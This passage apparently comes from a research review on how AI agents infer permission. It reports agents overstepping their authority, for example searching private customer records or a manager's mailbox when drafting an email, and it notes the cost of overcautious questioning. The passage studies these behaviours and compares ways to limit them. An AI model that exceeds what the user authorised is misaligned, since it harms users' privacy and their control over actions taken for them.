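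Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Their odds of overstepping were still 40% lower after the researchers adjusted for model, framework, effort level and subject area. This doesn't show that asking caused the difference, because agents may ask mainly when a limit is easy to notice. The simulated user was also ideal, since it always answered and refused every proposal that went too far.

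The paper concludes that someone who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That doesn't follow, because the benchmark's tasks came from known failures and put agents under pressure to overstep. But the benchmark counted only the unauthorised actions on its list, so it may have missed others.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 648 tasks that could each be done properly with some effort, but also offered a deliberately tempting, unauthorised short cut. In one task, an agent drafting a follow-up email had all the contact details it needed but could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The most capable of the 13 models tested overstepped in 43–61% of runs. These rates are high partly because the researchers normally kept a task only if an agent had taken a short cut in at least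 two of eight trial runs. Still, on 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run completed the task without overstepping, so the agents usually had an alternative. The most common fault was collecting too much data, often early in the task.

Less capable models overstepped less often, but some of them also completed few tasks. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 3% of runs and completed the task in 27%. A low rate of overstepping is therefore reassuring only if the agent also completes its tasks.

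The agents in these studies were language models that had learned to follow instructions, and none had an explicit speaker model. The results therefore show the danger of inferring permission but don't prove a fault in rational speech act models or inverse planning. An explicit model could make overreach easier to correct, because a developer could check whether it came from a wrong posterior, a low threshold or a missing limit. It could also make overreach worse if, like CLIPS, it drew few conclusions from what the user left unsaid.

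### What developers ask of their models

Developers also give their models written rules about interpretation. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and ask it to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the arguments would be too liberal.

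A user who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. The inferred wish is reason enough to tell the user something, but not always to act. Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what users "really" want, and they want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. But they list unnecessary questions during simple tasks among the faults that make Claude annoying and less useful.

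The document recommends more caution about instructions that unlock behaviour than about instructions that restrict it. This makes sense for permission in general, because an assistant that wrongly believes the user has allowed something may do damage, while the opposite mistake will usually just make it less helpful.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, models working as agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) also suggests reducing the impact of mistakes by expressing uncertainty, staying within bounds and giving users the information they need to make their own decisions.

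The two companies' advice is compatible, but Anthropic's examples are mostly about reading the request correctly, while the OpenAI passages focus more on what happens if the model misreads it. Limiting side effects helps even when the model doesn't realise it has misunderstood. Neither company's advice specifies how sure a model should be before it acts, so models have to learn from training what counts as interpreting a request "too liberally".

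These rules describe what the companies want, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always follow them. On AuthorizationBench's matched tasks with ordinary pressures, Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped in 25.1% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18.4%.

### Keeping an assistant within its scope

Zhang, Wan and colleagues tested several additions to the prompt. The table shows the averages across their seven models. Ideally, a model would call one tool for each necessary tool and miss none of the necessary ones.

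| What the prompt adds | Tools called per necessary tool | Share of necessary tools called |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.72 | 93% |
| An exact list of permitted tools | 0.96 | 95% |
| Do only what the user explicitly requested | 1.42 | 89% |
| Access as little data as possible | 1.18 | 86% |
| State what the user is asking for, then act | 1.74 | 96% |
| Ask a question if the request is ambiguous | 1.09 | 74% |

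An exact list worked best, but writing one requires knowing in advance which tools the request needs. When the list included spare tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to their number. A list that covers everything a banking assistant might need would therefore do little to keep it from looking at too much. Software that blocks unlisted tools would be harder to ignore than a prompt, but someone would still have to decide which tools to list.

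Having the model state the request before acting made almost no difference on average. The number of calls fell slightly for four models and rose for three, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-v3. Stating the request helps if the user sees it in time to object, but these models carried on right after stating it.

A method called SelfAudit worked better. The model lists the tools it plans to use, identifies the words in the request that justify each one, and removes any that it can't justify. In tests on moderate and vague requests with four of the models that overreached most, the number of tools called per necessary tool fell from 2.28 to 1.68, and the amount of private data accessed unnecessarily fell by 43%. But the models also called fewer of the necessary tools, 89% instead of 94%.

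The removal step accounted for most of the reduction. When the models only had to justify their plans, they called slightly more tools than before (2.42), as if having a reason were enough. In a separate test, one sentence telling models to call only the tools that the user's exact words required reduced the ratio by 24%, almost as much as the whole procedure did (26%). Models can also use vague wording to justify almost any call. When a user asked, "What's the latest on my social media?", one model planned five calls and kept four, arguing that messages, posts and changes in followers could all be "latest".

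Changing how an agent organises its work can reduce overreach, but with a much greater loss in task completion. Cao and colleagues tried a framework in which the agent makes a plan before carrying it out. With this framework, one Qwen model overstepped in 8% of runs instead of 61%. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

Confirmation is the most direct remedy, because the user can grant permission on the spot. A request for permission can be necessary even when the answer is almost certain, because the action isn't authorised until the user says yes. In value-of-information calculations, by contrast, a question is worthless if the assistant already knows the answer. In the table, asking cut unnecessary calls by more than half, from about 0.79 to 0.35 per necessary tool. It also reduced the share of necessary tools called to 74%,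 the lowest in the table. Both figures fell partly because the questions went unanswered in the benchmark, so a model that asked instead of acting made no calls.

Real users would answer, but they might also tire of being asked. Someone who has to approve every step may stop reading the requests, and their approval is then a weak safeguard. An assistant can instead ask once about a whole group of actions, such as deleting all 300 duplicates, and show the user exactly what it plans to delete.

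Another approach is to let the user's words set the limits and use inference only within them:

Best action = the permitted action with the highest sum over goals of P(goal | evidence) × value of the action for that goal

The instruction "Delete the old one" permits the assistant to delete either the old invoices or the old photos, and a speaker model can help it choose between them. If the assistant also becomes convinced that the user would like the new invoices gone, it can suggest deleting them, but it can't delete them without permission.

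The basic rational speech act model keeps its interpretations within such limits because its literal listener assigns zero probability to any goal that the words make false. More flexible versions lose this protection. Suppose "old" scores 0.9 for each of two old folders and 0.1 for the new invoices, to allow for mistakes, and the assistant starts with a 90% probability that the user wants the new invoices deleted and 5% for each old folder. After the user says "old", the literal listener still assigns a 50% probability to the new invoices. Inverse planning has no such limits of its own, since people's actions are often good evidence of what they want but seldom give anyone else permission to act on it.

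A literal limit would be too narrow, however. A person in the maze who asks for one red key may need two, and "open the door" implies fetching the key if the door is locked. Authorisation has to cover what the user clearly implied, and people don't always agree on what that is. The two annotators for Zhang, Wan and colleagues initially disagreed about 22 of 240 requests. Most disagreements were about whether asking for one thing also authorised looking up related details, and three were about whether a necessary earlier step counted as part of the request.

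The assistant therefore can't avoid interpreting instructions, but it can require clearer permission for actions that are harder to undo. It could fetch a second key on the basis of a hint, but it would need explicit permission to empty a folder that has no backup.
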